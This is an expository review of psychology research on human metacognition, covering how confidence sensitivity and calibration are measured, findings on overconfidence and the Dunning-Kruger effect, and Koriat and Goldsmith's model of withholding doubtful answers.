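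Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, use an extreme case to illustrate the effect of mixing easy and hard trials. Half the trials show nothing visible, so people guess and get 50 per cent right, and the other half are so clear that everyone gets them right. The overall score is 75 per cent, and people can very easily tell when to be confident. Rahnev and Fleming then reanalysed an experiment that had continually adjusted the difficulty to keep 31 people at about 71 per cent correct. Meta-d′/d′ was on average 0.18 higher when they included every level of difficulty than when they used only the level each person had seen most often, although d′ was about the same.

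They call this inflation, which is reasonable if the aim is to isolate the ability to monitor oneself. But someone who notices that a question is hard has learned something useful about her answer, even if noticing this took little insight into her own mind. Sensitivity itself, before any allowance for difficulty or knowledge, is more relevant to leverage. A person who is almost guessing may have a ratio of 1 and still be unable to find most of her mistakes.

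The ratio also does not completely remove the influence of task performance. Guggenmos tested this with data from 6,912 people in the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments. He computed d′ from half of each person's trials and the ratio from the other half, so that a chance error in d′ could not create a false relationship. The ratio still fell slightly as d′ rose. It was also erratic. Even among people with at least 400 trials, 2.4 per cent had negative ratios and 4 per cent had ratios above 1.5.

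It varies with people's general level of confidence too. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2021), in *Examining the robustness of the relationship between metacognitive efficiency and metacognitive bias*, showed this without changing anyone's answers. They took ratings on a four-point scale and converted them to three points in two ways. One merged the bottom two ratings, so that 1, 2, 3 and 4 became 1, 1, 2 and 3. The other merged the top two, giving 1, 2, 3 and 3, and so produced higher average confidence. In all three tasks they examined, the version with higher confidence gave a higher ratio, by between 0.14 and 0.31 standard deviations. An overconfident person may therefore appear to monitor herself more efficiently than she does. (A rating of 4 is not a probability, however, so experiments with such scales can't show directly whether anyone is overconfident.)

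The ratio also depends on how cautiously people respond. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, Desender and colleagues (2022) found that it changed when they asked people to favour speed or accuracy. They propose a different measure, based on how evidence accumulates over time, that does not depend on caution.

In the most thorough comparison so far, *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on six large datasets. To check that they measured what they should, he altered the confidence ratings in a few per cent of trials, lowering them by one point for right answers and raising them by one point for wrong ones. Every measure fell. He then compared easy and hard versions of the same task. The area under the type 2 ROC curve was 2.29 standard deviations higher on the easiest version than on the hardest.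 The ratio meta-d′/d′ was only 0.18 standard deviations lower, so it corrects for difficulty quite well but slightly overcorrects.

Rahnev's most awkward result is that a person's ratio on one day poorly predicted their ratio on another, in the one experiment that tested people on several days. The test–retest reliability was 0.42 even with 400 trials a day, and researchers often treat anything below 0.5 as poor. This gives little support to the idea that the ratio measures a lasting trait, though the result comes from 70 people doing a single perceptual task.

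He concludes that no measure is perfect and that none clearly beats the ratio, which he still recommends as the default. He also warns against assuming that a value below 1 means that evidence was lost before the confidence judgement. The ratio will also be lower if a person's cutoff for being sure varies from trial to trial, even if she has all the evidence, so the ratio alone does not distinguish lost evidence from evidence used inconsistently.

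### Choosing what to doubt and how much

Suppose Ada, Ben and Clara can each look up 40 of their answers in a reliable reference book and correct any mistakes. Ada has no reason to choose one answer over another, so she can expect to find 12 of her 30 mistakes and finish with 82 right answers. Ben and Clara each look up the 40 answers they are least sure of, find 24 mistakes and finish with 94 right answers. Clara's overconfidence does no harm here, because she only has to rank her answers by confidence, and how well that ranking picks out her mistakes depends on her sensitivity.

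Now suppose they decide how many answers to look up. They lose one point for each look-up and four for each mistake left uncorrected. Looking up an answer is worthwhile if it has more than a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, that is, if confidence is below 75 per cent.

Ben looks up the 40 answers that he rated at 40 per cent. He uses 40 points and corrects 24 mistakes, which saves 96, so he gains 56. Clara's confidence never falls below 80 per cent, so she looks up nothing and keeps all 30 of her mistakes. Ada is 70 per cent confident of everything and looks up all 100 answers. She uses 100 points to save 120, a gain of only 20. Her final answers are the most reliable because all 100 are right, but she had no idea which ones to doubt and had to check two and a half times as many as Ben.

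Calibration matters for this second kind of decision because the person has to weigh her chance of being wrong against the downsides of doing something about it. The same is true when she decides whether to withhold an answer. The exam student in Fleming's example may know which chapter is her weakest and still stop studying too soon, because she overestimates how well she knows all of them.

Poor calibration affects such a decision only if it moves confidence across the threshold for acting. If each uncorrected mistake lost eight points instead of four, any answer with confidence below 87.5 per cent would be worth looking up. Clara would then look up the 40 answers she rated at 80 per cent, just as Ben would look up his 40, and her overconfidence would not lose her any points.

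## How accurately people judge their own confidence

Most people who take a general-knowledge test are overconfident, though they are somewhat more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips concluded this in 1982 after reviewing the early calibration studies. Many of those studies asked people to choose between two answers and say how likely they were to be right, from 50 to 100 per cent. In a 1977 study, people stated odds instead. When they put the odds at ten thousand to one or better in their favour, they were still wrong about one time in ten.

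The gap between people's confidence and their accuracy depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed 92 people twelve children's drawings and asked whether each child was European or Asian. People got 53 per cent right, barely better than chance, but their confidence averaged 68 per cent. The gap was smaller on easier tests, and people who got more than about 80 per cent right tended to be underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

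Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, found both halves of the effect in one experiment. He took the 190 possible pairs of the 20 most populous American cities and gave each of 200 people 20 pairs at random. For each pair, such as Denver and Phoenix, they chose the larger city and stated their confidence. He counted a pair as hard if fewer than 75 per cent of the answers were right, and as easy if more were.

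| | Average confidence | Proportion correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| Easy pairs | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| All pairs | 79.8% | 68.0% |

People did notice some of the difficulty, since they were about ten points less confident of the hard pairs. But their accuracy was 47 points lower. On the hard pairs they did worse than they would have by guessing, so some of these pairs must have been deceptive in the way that Koriat's questions were. (Phoenix is larger than Denver.)

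### Whether a rational person would do better

Dorst, a philosopher, rejects psychologists' common inference that such results show people are irrational. He argues that a person's evidence can justify more confidence than her score does.

A person can be certain to be badly calibrated without having made a mistake. Suppose an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone is about to draw one coin and toss it ten times. A rational person is 60 per cent confident of heads on each toss, but the coin will land heads either every time or never, so her confidence cannot match the frequency of heads.

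Dorst's main argument in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (2020) is that even a perfectly calibrated person can look miscalibrated when researchers sort questions by how well people did on them. He imagines a woman called Bianca who can tell a coin's bias exactly from its markings. Each coin has a 50 to 100 per cent chance of landing heads, and she always predicts heads, with confidence equal to that chance. Over all her predictions she is perfectly calibrated. But in batches of tosses where 60 per cent came up heads, her confidence averages 72.7 per cent, and in batches where 90 per cent did, it averages 77 per cent. Her confidence doesn't fall as far as her accuracy in bad batches because they are partly due to bad luck, which she can't see in the coins' markings. So even Bianca shows a hard-easy effect, with too much confidence in the hard batches and too little in the easy ones. In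 the extreme case, which Dorst calls a trick test, an experimenter takes any set of claims and secretly removes all the true ones. Anyone who takes the test will then be overconfident, however rational she is.

Dorst thinks we can learn something about people's rationality from their calibration. Suppose Calvin is 80 per cent confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. On one set of starting assumptions, this result should raise our estimate of the chance that he is substantially more confident than his evidence warrants from 37.5 to 78 per cent. But if we know that answers on the test will be right ten percentage points less often than test-takers' evidence would suggest, the same result should lower our estimate to 22 per cent.

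He therefore compares people with a simulated Bianca instead of with perfect calibration. In the city experiment, people's accuracy rose less steeply with their confidence than hers did, so they were not perfectly rational. The simulation came much closer to people's results when Dorst added random errors to her readings, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Even then, only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had 51.5 per cent correct or less, whereas people got 45.2 per cent correct on the hard pairs. Dorst then supposed that misleading evidence comes in clusters, so that someone who is wrong about one city is likely to be wrong about others too. This version fitted well with smaller random errors, of 15 points, but he adopted it only after seeing the data and warns readers not to rely on it much.

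The argument accounts well for the hard-easy effect, because researchers who sort questions by their results will find some such effect in anyone. It accounts less well for the 12-point gap over all the pairs, which nobody had picked for their difficulty. To explain that gap without irrationality, Dorst has to suppose that the sizes of American cities are a misleading subject. They may well be, since the test asked about the city proper, and people probably know more about how famous a city is or how large its whole urban area is. But if subjects mislead people only by chance, people should be underconfident about roughly as many subjects as they are overconfident about. Peter Juslin and colleagues found some support for this in 2000, when they compared many earlier studies. Overconfidence was clear in studies where the researchers had selected the questions, and nearly disappeared in those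 where the questions were drawn at random from some domain. However, Dorst and other researchers have found overconfidence with random questions too.

Even a rational person's stated confidence can be inaccurate. With random errors of 30 points, someone whose evidence warrants 70 per cent confidence could easily say 50 or 100. A contestant who is 75 per cent confident of answers that are right 45 per cent of the time will take bad risks whether or not she is rational. Whether she is rational matters more for what would help her. If her evidence is misleading, she needs new evidence, because going over the same evidence more carefully won't do much good.

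### Overestimating, overplacing and being too certain

Don Moore and Paul Healy pointed out in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008) that researchers had used "overconfidence" to mean three things. People may overestimate themselves, for instance by thinking they got five questions right when they got three. They may also overrate themselves relative to others (overplacement) or be too certain that they know the truth (overprecision).

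People's errors in estimating their own performance and in comparing it with others' often go in opposite directions. When Moore and Healy gave people trivia quizzes, those who took a hard quiz tended to overestimate their scores but believe they had done worse than others. Those who took an easy quiz tended to underestimate their scores but believe they had done better than others. Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when judging others.

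It is misleading to say that people generally think too highly of themselves. Suppose everyone expects quiz scores to average 5 out of 10, and then everyone gets 2 on a hard quiz. One contestant noticed that she was struggling, so she guesses that she got 3. She knows less about how the others did, so she guesses that they got 4. She has overestimated her own score by one point, but she also wrongly places herself one point below the others. On an easy quiz where everyone gets 8, the same reasoning might lead her to guess 7 for herself and 6 for the others, which would reverse both errors.

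The third kind is the most common. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains a figure, such as the length of the Amazon. These ranges can miss half the time. In an early study, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked for ranges that should have missed the truth 2 per cent of the time, but the ranges missed about 40 per cent of the time.

Dorst suggests that rational people might do as badly. A 90 per cent range of 1,000 to 5,000 miles amounts to two claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, that the river is at least 1,000 miles long and that it is at most 5,000. In his simulations of hard tests, at most about 75 per cent of the claims that a rational person holds with 95 per cent confidence are true. The two claims can't both be false, so if each is false a quarter of the time, the range will miss the true length half the time. This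 explains how moderate overconfidence in each claim can become severe in the range, but it assumes that the test is hard. Ranges are too narrow in nearly every study, and if misleading questions were just a matter of luck, many studies should have ranges that are too wide.

People can also be too uncertain. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2025) had 381 baseball fans predict the winners of ten games and then estimate what percentage of the other participants would get each possible score. The distributions they estimated had an average variance of 5.6, compared with 2.4 for the actual scores. The fans expected far more very high and very low scores than there were, perhaps because they knew so little about how strangers would do.

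### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The best-known claim about how people overrate themselves relative to others comes from Justin Kruger and David Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They tested students on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them how they had done compared with their peers. The students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile (better than 12 per cent of the others) but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that the skills needed to write grammatically, for example, are also needed to recognise bad grammar, so people who lack these skills can't see that they lack them.

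Critics replied that two ordinary facts could produce the pattern. One is that most people rate themselves somewhat above average on many tasks. The other is regression to the mean, in which people with extreme values on one measurement tend to have less extreme values on another that is only loosely related to it.

If students had no idea how well they did on a test and all put themselves at the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter would overrate themselves by about 50 points, since their actual average is about the 12th percentile. The top quarter, whose actual average is about the 87th, would underrate themselves by about 25. A graph of these results would look rather like Kruger and Dunning's, although the best students in this example have no more insight into their performance than the worst. Random error in the test adds to the effect, because some students in the bottom quarter scored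 below their actual ability.

Regression to the mean still misleads researchers. Earlier studies found that performance declined less over a memory task among highly overconfident children than among less overconfident ones, which suggested that overconfidence helped them learn. *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* replicated the finding with 30 children aged six to eight, then traced it, partly through simulation, to regression to the mean and the way participants were selected.

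Later evidence supports part of Kruger and Dunning's claim. In 2021 Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic tests with much larger groups and fitted a model of how a rational person would estimate their own score. The model reproduced the general pattern even without the assumption that unskilled people have a special lack of insight, but it fitted better when low scorers could be worse at telling whether each answer was right.

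Tournament chess players tend to overestimate their ability, even though they know their Elo rating, a public score based on their results. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 players in 22 countries, who had typically competed for almost two decades. On average, they believed their real ability was 89 points above their rating. Under the Elo formula, a player 89 points stronger than her opponent would be expected to score about five points in every eight games. Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while top-rated players were well calibrated. A year later, only 11.3 per cent of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve.

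UCLA Anderson Review presents the chess survey as an answer to the statistical objections and perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the Dunning-Kruger effect. Ratings reflect many games, so luck affects them less than it affects a single quiz score. A player who has had a bad run is still right to think she is better than her rating, but if bad runs were the whole explanation, far more than 11.3 per cent should have caught up. The survey gives less support to Kruger and Dunning's explanation of the effect. A weak chess player can tell from her rating that she is weak, even if she can't recognise her own bad moves. If she still overestimates herself, something other than a lack of skill must be responsible, such as a wish to think well of herself or a belief that she is improving.

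### Forecasters, physicians and eyewitnesses

The chess players are evidence against the common view that good feedback makes people well calibrated. The standard example supporting that view is weather forecasting. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported in 1977 that when American forecasters gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rained close to 70 per cent of the time, and much the same was true of other percentages. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, attribute such results to the quick feedback forecasters get on whether it rained.

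Chess players learn their results as quickly as weather forecasters do, but they get less feedback on their confidence. A forecaster states a probability each day and can later check how often it rained on the days she said 70 per cent. A chess player learns how strong she is, but she does not usually record her chance of winning before each game, and she can blame a loss on tiredness or a lucky opponent. A forecaster also has little of her self-image at stake in whether it rains.

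Physicians often have neither kind of feedback, because many patients recover or go elsewhere and the physician never learns whether the diagnosis was right. In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead published a study of physicians who had examined 1,531 patients with a cough and estimated the probability that each had pneumonia. X-rays later showed that most of the patients given a high probability did not have it. The estimates still had some sensitivity, since patients given higher probabilities had pneumonia more often. Lack of feedback may not be the whole reason for the poor calibration. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so a cautious physician may overstate the probability, while a forecaster has less reason to lean one way.

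John Wixted and Gary Wells argued in 2017 that the confidence of eyewitnesses to crimes, long thought worthless, is informative when a witness first identifies someone at a fair line-up. A fair line-up, in their sense, requires among other things that there is only one suspect, who doesn't stand out, that the officer in charge doesn't know who the suspect is, and that the witness is told beforehand that the culprit may not be there. If the officer records the witness's confidence immediately, highly confident identifications of a suspect are right well over 90 per cent of the time, and hesitant ones are much less reliable. The exact figure is lower when the police put innocent suspects in line-ups more often, because confident witnesses then pick an innocent suspect more often.

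Confidence stated later, in court, is a much weaker guide to accuracy. By then the witness may have seen the suspect again, or heard an officer say that she picked the right person. In a 1998 experiment by Wells and Amy Bradfield, people who had all picked the wrong man became far more confident after hearing a similar remark, and remembered having been confident from the start. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined the trial records of people whom DNA evidence later cleared. In more than half of the cases involving a mistaken witness, the witness had been unsure at first but lost those doubts before the trial. Feedback makes confidence more accurate only if it depends on whether the witness was right, and an officer's praise depends only on what the officer believes.

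### One ability or several

Forecasters are well calibrated about rain, but we can't tell from Murphy and Winkler's results whether forecasters would judge their memory equally well. The answer may differ for calibration and sensitivity.

People's confidence usually has moderate sensitivity. In the 16 data sets described earlier, it carried about three quarters of the information that an ideal observer's confidence would have. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) tested 181 young adults on four tasks of 40 trials each and measured the ratio meta-d′/d′. Participants had to remember which words they had seen together, answer general-knowledge questions, judge which of two circles held more dots, and add up the numbers in a string like "7A5N2" while remembering its letters. The ratio was highest for the word pairs and general knowledge, and lowest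 for the dots. This may be because people who feel they won't remember something stop searching their memory, and so know that their answer is a guess. The general-knowledge ratio may also have been higher because the test mixed easy and hard questions, which raises the ratio.

If self-monitoring is a single ability, people with a high ratio in one task should have high ratios in the others. Using a statistical model that estimates the whole group at once, Mazancieux and colleagues found correlations of 0.28 to 0.69 between pairs of tasks. Only the lowest, between dots and word pairs, might have been zero. When they calculated each person's ratio separately, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.25. Other results are also mixed. In *Intention offloading*, the ratios for two perceptual tasks correlated with each other but not with anything in a memory task. However, *Metacognitive Ability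 and the Precision of Confidence* reports a correlation of 0.37 between a memory task and one in which people learned from rewards that sometimes switched.

Low correlations are hard to interpret because the measure is so unstable. If monitoring were a single ability, and the ratio measured it in every task with the reliability of 0.42 that Rahnev found, two tasks would correlate at only about 0.42. A correlation of 0.37 is therefore weak evidence for several abilities, though it doesn't rule them out. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, a meta-analysis, also describes the evidence as inconclusive. Mazancieux and colleagues think that both general and task-specific processes are involved, which seems the safest reading.

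Questionnaires are not a reliable way to measure how well people monitor their own thinking. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, people who said they closely monitored their thinking tended to have confidence that was worse at separating their right and wrong answers on a reasoning test. But measures based on signal detection theory showed no relationship with the questionnaire.

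### Whether some people are overconfident in general

People's overall level of confidence is more stable than their ability to tell which of their answers are wrong. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, 120 volunteers played a short perceptual game 15 times over eight weeks, and their average confidence had a test-retest reliability of 0.86. The game adjusted its difficulty to keep accuracy steady, so differences in confidence between people did not simply reflect differences in score. However, the study used only one game, and psychologists have disagreed since at least the 1990s about whether people who are overconfident in one kind of task are overconfident in others. Several new studies on this question have appeared since 2023.

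In 2023 Asher Lawson, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll reported that overestimation, overplacement and overprecision were all positively correlated (0.22 to 0.59), which suggested a general trait of overconfidence. But in such studies a person's score affects how overconfident she appears, even if her view of herself stays the same. Binnendyk and Pennycook tried to avoid this problem with a task in which people have almost no idea how well they are doing. A blurry image appears for a fraction of a second, and the person says whether it showed, for example, a chimpanzee or a baseball player. People got about 59 per cent right, and their estimates of their scores did not rise with their actual scores. Those who gave high estimates were more likely to claim familiarity with things the experimenters had made up and to believe conspiracy theories.

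Li and colleagues were more sceptical. Their baseball fans also did a reasoning test and guessed the weights of people in photographs. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.12 for overestimation and 0.10 for overplacement. On average, the fans overestimated their scores by 3.6 points out of 10 when guessing weights but slightly underestimated them on the reasoning test. Excessive certainty was more consistent across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.68. But when Li and colleagues asked 242 other people how sure they were of a single estimate in four different ways, including a rating scale and a bet with real money, the answers had an average correlation of only 0.11. A simulation of people with coherent beliefs and equally noisy answers gave an average correlation of 0.46. Li and colleagues suspect that most people have only a vague sense of certainty and improvise an answer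 to each question.

The two sides then ran a joint study, agreeing on the tests and registering their predictions in advance. In *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, 942 American adults did several new tasks in which success was apparently a matter of luck. People who expected to do well in one task tended to expect the same in the others, and the paper concludes that overconfidence "might be" a trait. Li and colleagues object that all the tasks used much the same method, which can make people look more consistent than they are. In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) report what they call core overconfidence, a tendency common to all three kinds of overconfidence and stable over short and long periods. They say that the personality measures linked to it mostly predict either confidence or accuracy, not both.

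The disagreement is partly about how consistent a tendency must be across tasks to count as a trait. Lawson and colleagues accept that the correlations between single measures are usually modest, and get their result by combining many measures. This can make a large difference even when correlations are as low as the 0.12 that Li and colleagues found for overestimation. If ten tasks all correlated at that level because of a single tendency, a person's average over the ten would have a reliability of 0.58, which is enough to detect a real difference between groups of people. But with a correlation of 0.12, someone who overestimates herself badly on one quiz has learned very little about whether she will do so on a different kind of test.

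## Withholding doubtful answers

People's confidence is some guide to which of their answers are wrong, and the simplest way to use it is to withhold the answers they doubt. A quiz contestant can pass, a student can leave a question blank, and a witness can say she doesn't remember.

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, measured how much people gain by withholding doubtful answers, using two scores. Quantity is the share of all the questions that a person answers correctly, and accuracy is the share of her answers that are correct. Suppose five people were present at a crime, and a witness names three of them and nobody else. Her quantity is 60 per cent and her accuracy is 100 per cent. If she also names someone who wasn't there, her quantity stays the same and her accuracy falls to 75 per cent. When people have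 to answer every question, both scores equal the proportion correct, so the scores can differ only if people may withhold answers.

### Koriat and Goldsmith's model

In the model, a person who faces a question does four things:

1. She retrieves the best answer she can find.
2. She assesses the probability that it is right.
3. She sets a threshold, which depends on what she would gain from a right answer and lose from a wrong one.
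4. She gives the answer if its probability reaches the threshold, and otherwise withholds it.

The best threshold is easy to work out if her confidence is well calibrated. Suppose a right answer earns g, a wrong one loses l, and a withheld one earns nothing. Giving an answer that has probability p of being right then earns pg − (1 − p)l on average, which is positive when

p > l / (g + l)

If a mistake loses as much as a right answer earns, she should give any answer that is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If a mistake loses ten times as much, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

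The accuracy of the answers she keeps also depends on her confidence. Using the earlier symbols, where wⱼ is the share of answers at confidence level j and pⱼ the proportion of them that are correct, a threshold of t gives

P(correct | confidence ≥ t) = Σ wⱼpⱼ / Σ wⱼ

with both sums taken over the levels at or above t.

The three test-takers each got 70 of 100 questions right. Ben was 90 per cent confident of 60 answers and 40 per cent confident of the rest. If he withholds answers below a threshold of 50 per cent confidence, he gives only the 60, of which 54 are right. His accuracy rises from 70 to 90 per cent, but he gives 54 right answers instead of 70. Ada was 70 per cent confident of every answer, so she gives either all of them or none, and gains no accuracy. Clara was 100 per cent confident of the answers Ben was 90 per cent confident of, and 80 per cent confident of the rest. She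 could do as well as Ben, but only with a threshold above 80 per cent.

The gain also follows from the type 2 hit rate and false alarm rate, which are here the shares of right and wrong answers that a person keeps:

odds of being right after withholding = odds before × hit rate / false alarm rate

Ben keeps 77 per cent of his right answers and 20 per cent of his wrong ones, which multiplies the odds that an answer he gives is right by about 3.9, from 7 to 3 up to 9 to 1. Ada's two rates are equal at every threshold, so her odds never change. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on one's type 2 ROC curve, and sensitivity determines which points are on the curve. Sensitivity therefore limits how much accuracy anyone can gain by withholding answers, however cautious they are. Someone with perfect sensitivity could reach 100 per cent accuracy without withholding any right answers.

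For everyone else, raising the threshold sacrifices more correct answers for each further gain in accuracy. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person whose confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. If her confidence varies continuously and her threshold is t, her accuracy is (1 + t)/2 and her quantity is (1 − t²)/2. Raising the threshold from 0 to 50 per cent improves her accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent and reduces her quantity from 50 to 37.5 per cent. Raising it to 80 per cent improves her accuracy by only another 15 points, to 90 per cent, and reduces her quantity by 19.5 points, to 18 per cent. The loss grows because the first answers she withholds are mostly wrong, while those she withholds as the threshold rises above 50 per cent are mostly right.

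### What people do when they can skip questions

Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model on 71 students at the University of Haifa with 60 general-knowledge questions. About half the students had to recall the answers, and the others chose from five options. Everyone first answered every question, guessing if necessary, and stated their confidence. They then took the same test again, but could skip questions. This time they earned one shekel for each right answer and lost money for each wrong one, one shekel for some students and ten for the rest.

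The students who faced the larger penalty happened to know more. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008), in *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness*, give results for the second test that allow for this difference:

| | No skipping | Skipping, small penalty | Skipping, large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: accuracy | 46.7% | 77.5% | 87.1% |
| Recall: quantity | 46.7% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
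| Multiple choice: accuracy | 63.5% | 85.3% | 90.3% |
| Multiple choice: quantity | 63.5% | 49.1% | 41.9% |

When students who had to recall the answers could skip questions under the small penalty, their accuracy rose by about 31 points and their quantity fell by 6. The large penalty raised accuracy by another 10 points and lowered quantity by another 4, a smaller gain in accuracy for each point of quantity lost, as the model predicts.

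Koriat and Goldsmith estimated each student's threshold by finding the confidence level that best separated the answers the student gave from those the student withheld. A single threshold correctly classified 92 per cent of the decisions. The average was 61 per cent under the small penalty and 84 per cent under the large one, whereas the ideal thresholds for a well-calibrated person are 50 and 91. The students therefore adjusted in the right direction but by less than the stakes warranted. (The method picks the highest threshold that fits, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.)

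The students also relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified. In the recall test, confidence had a rank correlation (gamma) of 0.97 with giving an answer, but 0.87 with being right. Koriat and Goldsmith suppose that the students had no better basis for deciding whether to answer.

That reliance is harmful when a question is deceptive. In a second experiment, 30 students answered ordinary questions mixed with deceptive ones, such as who composed the "Unfinished Symphony". It was Schubert, but many people confidently say Mozart or Beethoven. A mistake lost as much money as a right answer earned. When the students could skip questions, the share of their answers that were right rose from 28 to 75 per cent on the ordinary questions but only from 12 to 21 per cent on the deceptive ones, so the deceptive questions they chose to answer lost them money overall.

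On the deceptive questions, students were less sensitive to whether their answers were right. Going by the group averages, they kept roughly 64 per cent of their right answers and 32 per cent of their wrong ones, compared with 80 and 10 per cent on the ordinary questions. They were no more reckless with the deceptive questions, since their estimated thresholds were about the same for both kinds, at 68 and 63 per cent. Difficulty doesn't explain the difference either. When Koriat and Goldsmith combined very hard questions with some of the ordinary ones, students got just 11 per cent right if they had to answer every question, but skipping raised their accuracy to 63 per cent. If people were more confident of their wrong answers than of their right ones, as Koriat found for some questions, withholding the doubtful answers would lower their accuracy.

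People who monitor themselves poorly may also choose worse thresholds. Goldsmith and Koriat compared the eight best and eight worst monitors from the first experiment's recall test. The two groups had known about the same number of answers. Under the large penalty, the worst monitors would have earned most by giving only answers they were completely sure of. Their average threshold was 57 per cent, and they earned 29 points less than they could have. The best monitors lost only 5 points through their choice of threshold. With only eight people in each group, the difference may be partly due to chance.

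Children are also more accurate when they can decline to answer. Goldsmith and Koriat describe a study in which children aged 8 to 12 watched a slide show about a family picnic and then answered questions about it. Their accuracy was 68 per cent when they had to answer, 81 per cent when they could decline, and 88 per cent when they also had a strong incentive to be accurate.

### Giving a vaguer answer

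A witness who isn't sure that an accident happened at 6.13 can say that it happened between 6.00 and 6.30. A range is always at least as likely to be right as any single time within it, so witnesses can improve their accuracy without withholding an answer altogether, though the answer they give is less informative.

In experiments that Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer published in 2002, people gave two answers to each question. Asked when Boris Becker last won Wimbledon, for example, they gave a three-year period and a ten-year period. About 30 per cent of the narrow answers and 75 per cent of the wide ones were right. People then chose which of the two they would give as an expert witness before a government committee. They chose the narrow answer about 40 per cent of the time, and about 60 per cent of all their chosen answers were right. They chose fairly well, since the narrow answers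 they chose were right about half the time and those they rejected were right only about a fifth of the time.

The researchers considered two explanations of how people choose between a narrow answer and a wide one. People may give the most precise answer that reaches their confidence threshold, or they may weigh how likely each answer is to be right against how useful it would be. Their choice depended mainly on their confidence in the narrow answer. This favours the first explanation, because under the second, people should have given the wide answer more readily the surer they were of it, and they did not.

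People also become vaguer as they forget. In a later experiment, participants read about an argument in a bar and answered questions about details such as times and heights. They preferred the vaguer answer 43 per cent of the time immediately afterwards and 75 per cent a week later. They seem to have been aiming for answers that were about 80 per cent likely to be right, but their accuracy fell well short of that, especially after a delay. This was partly because they were overconfident in their precise answers, by 16 points at first and by 32 points a day later.

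People are only willing to be so vague. Saying that a man in the story drank between 0 and 15 beers would be safe but almost useless. When people in another version of the experiment could give a range of any width, they still said "don't know" 18 per cent of the time. Goldsmith and Koriat conclude that people withhold an answer if they can't make it both informative enough and likely enough to be right.

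### Higham's alternative

Koriat and Goldsmith's method relies on confidence ratings. The psychologist Philip Higham accepts much the same account of how people decide whether to answer, but measures those decisions without ratings. He treats giving an answer as a sign of high confidence and withholding it as a sign of low confidence. He calculates people's sensitivity and their bias towards answering from the shares of right and wrong answers that they give.

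Higham used this method to re-examine a classic memory experiment. People study pairs of weakly related words and later try to recall the second word of each pair. They do better when the cue is the word they studied with it than when it is a new word with a stronger link to the answer. Psychologists had taken this to mean that the studied cue was better at bringing the answer to mind. Higham found that people who had to answer produced the right word equally often with either cue. When the cue was new, however, they often failed to recognise that the word was right, and withheld it. (A later study, which balanced the strength of the cues, found that retrieval mattered as well.)

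Goldsmith and Koriat object that Higham's measure of bias combines how confident people are with how confident they must be before they will answer. Suppose Ben and Clara both withhold any answer they think less than 50 per cent likely to be right. Ben withholds 40 answers and Clara withholds none. On Higham's measure, Clara has a stronger bias towards answering. On Goldsmith and Koriat's, she has the same threshold as Ben but is overconfident, so advising her to be more careful about penalties would not address her overconfidence.

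Some multiple-choice exams have five options and deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, so the best threshold for answering is 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent. That is the chance of guessing correctly at random, so a student loses nothing on average by answering everything. Describing his research for the University of Southampton, Higham reports that people taking tests with such penalties are underconfident, by which he means that they withhold too many answers and get lower scores than they could. But we can't tell from a student's decisions alone whether she withholds too much because she underrates her answers or because she rates them correctly and is too afraid of the penalty.

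Higham's method also assumes that people decide whether to answer according to their confidence. Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat, in *Metacognitive Control of Memory Reporting*, consider this the main difference between the two approaches, because some people's decisions follow their confidence less closely. In one study that Goldsmith and Koriat cite, the correlation between confidence and giving an answer was 0.83 among people with schizophrenia and 0.94 among others. On the other hand, a decision to answer has consequences, whereas people may improvise their confidence ratings, as Li, Hale and Moore suspected. If they do, a threshold estimated from those ratings would be unreliable.

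Neither method replaces looking at accuracy and quantity separately. Goldsmith and colleagues imagine two students who take a 100-question exam with the quarter-point penalty. One answers every question and gets 80 right, while the other answers only 75, all correctly. Both score 75, but only the second student's answers can be trusted without checking.

### Withholding and suspending judgement

Suspending judgement on a question means considering it and ending up neither believing nor disbelieving an answer. A contestant who passes when asked for the capital of Australia may have suspended judgement, or she may think it is Sydney but keep quiet because she would lose points for a wrong answer.

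Even people who answer "don't know" may still have a rough idea of the answer, such as that a man drank several beers. Goldsmith and Koriat asked people in the bar-argument experiment to return to the questions they had answered "don't know" and give a range they were completely sure was right. Their ranges were about half as wide as those of people who had read the story with all the numbers blacked out. They were also more likely to be right than ranges of the same width from people who had only common sense to rely on.

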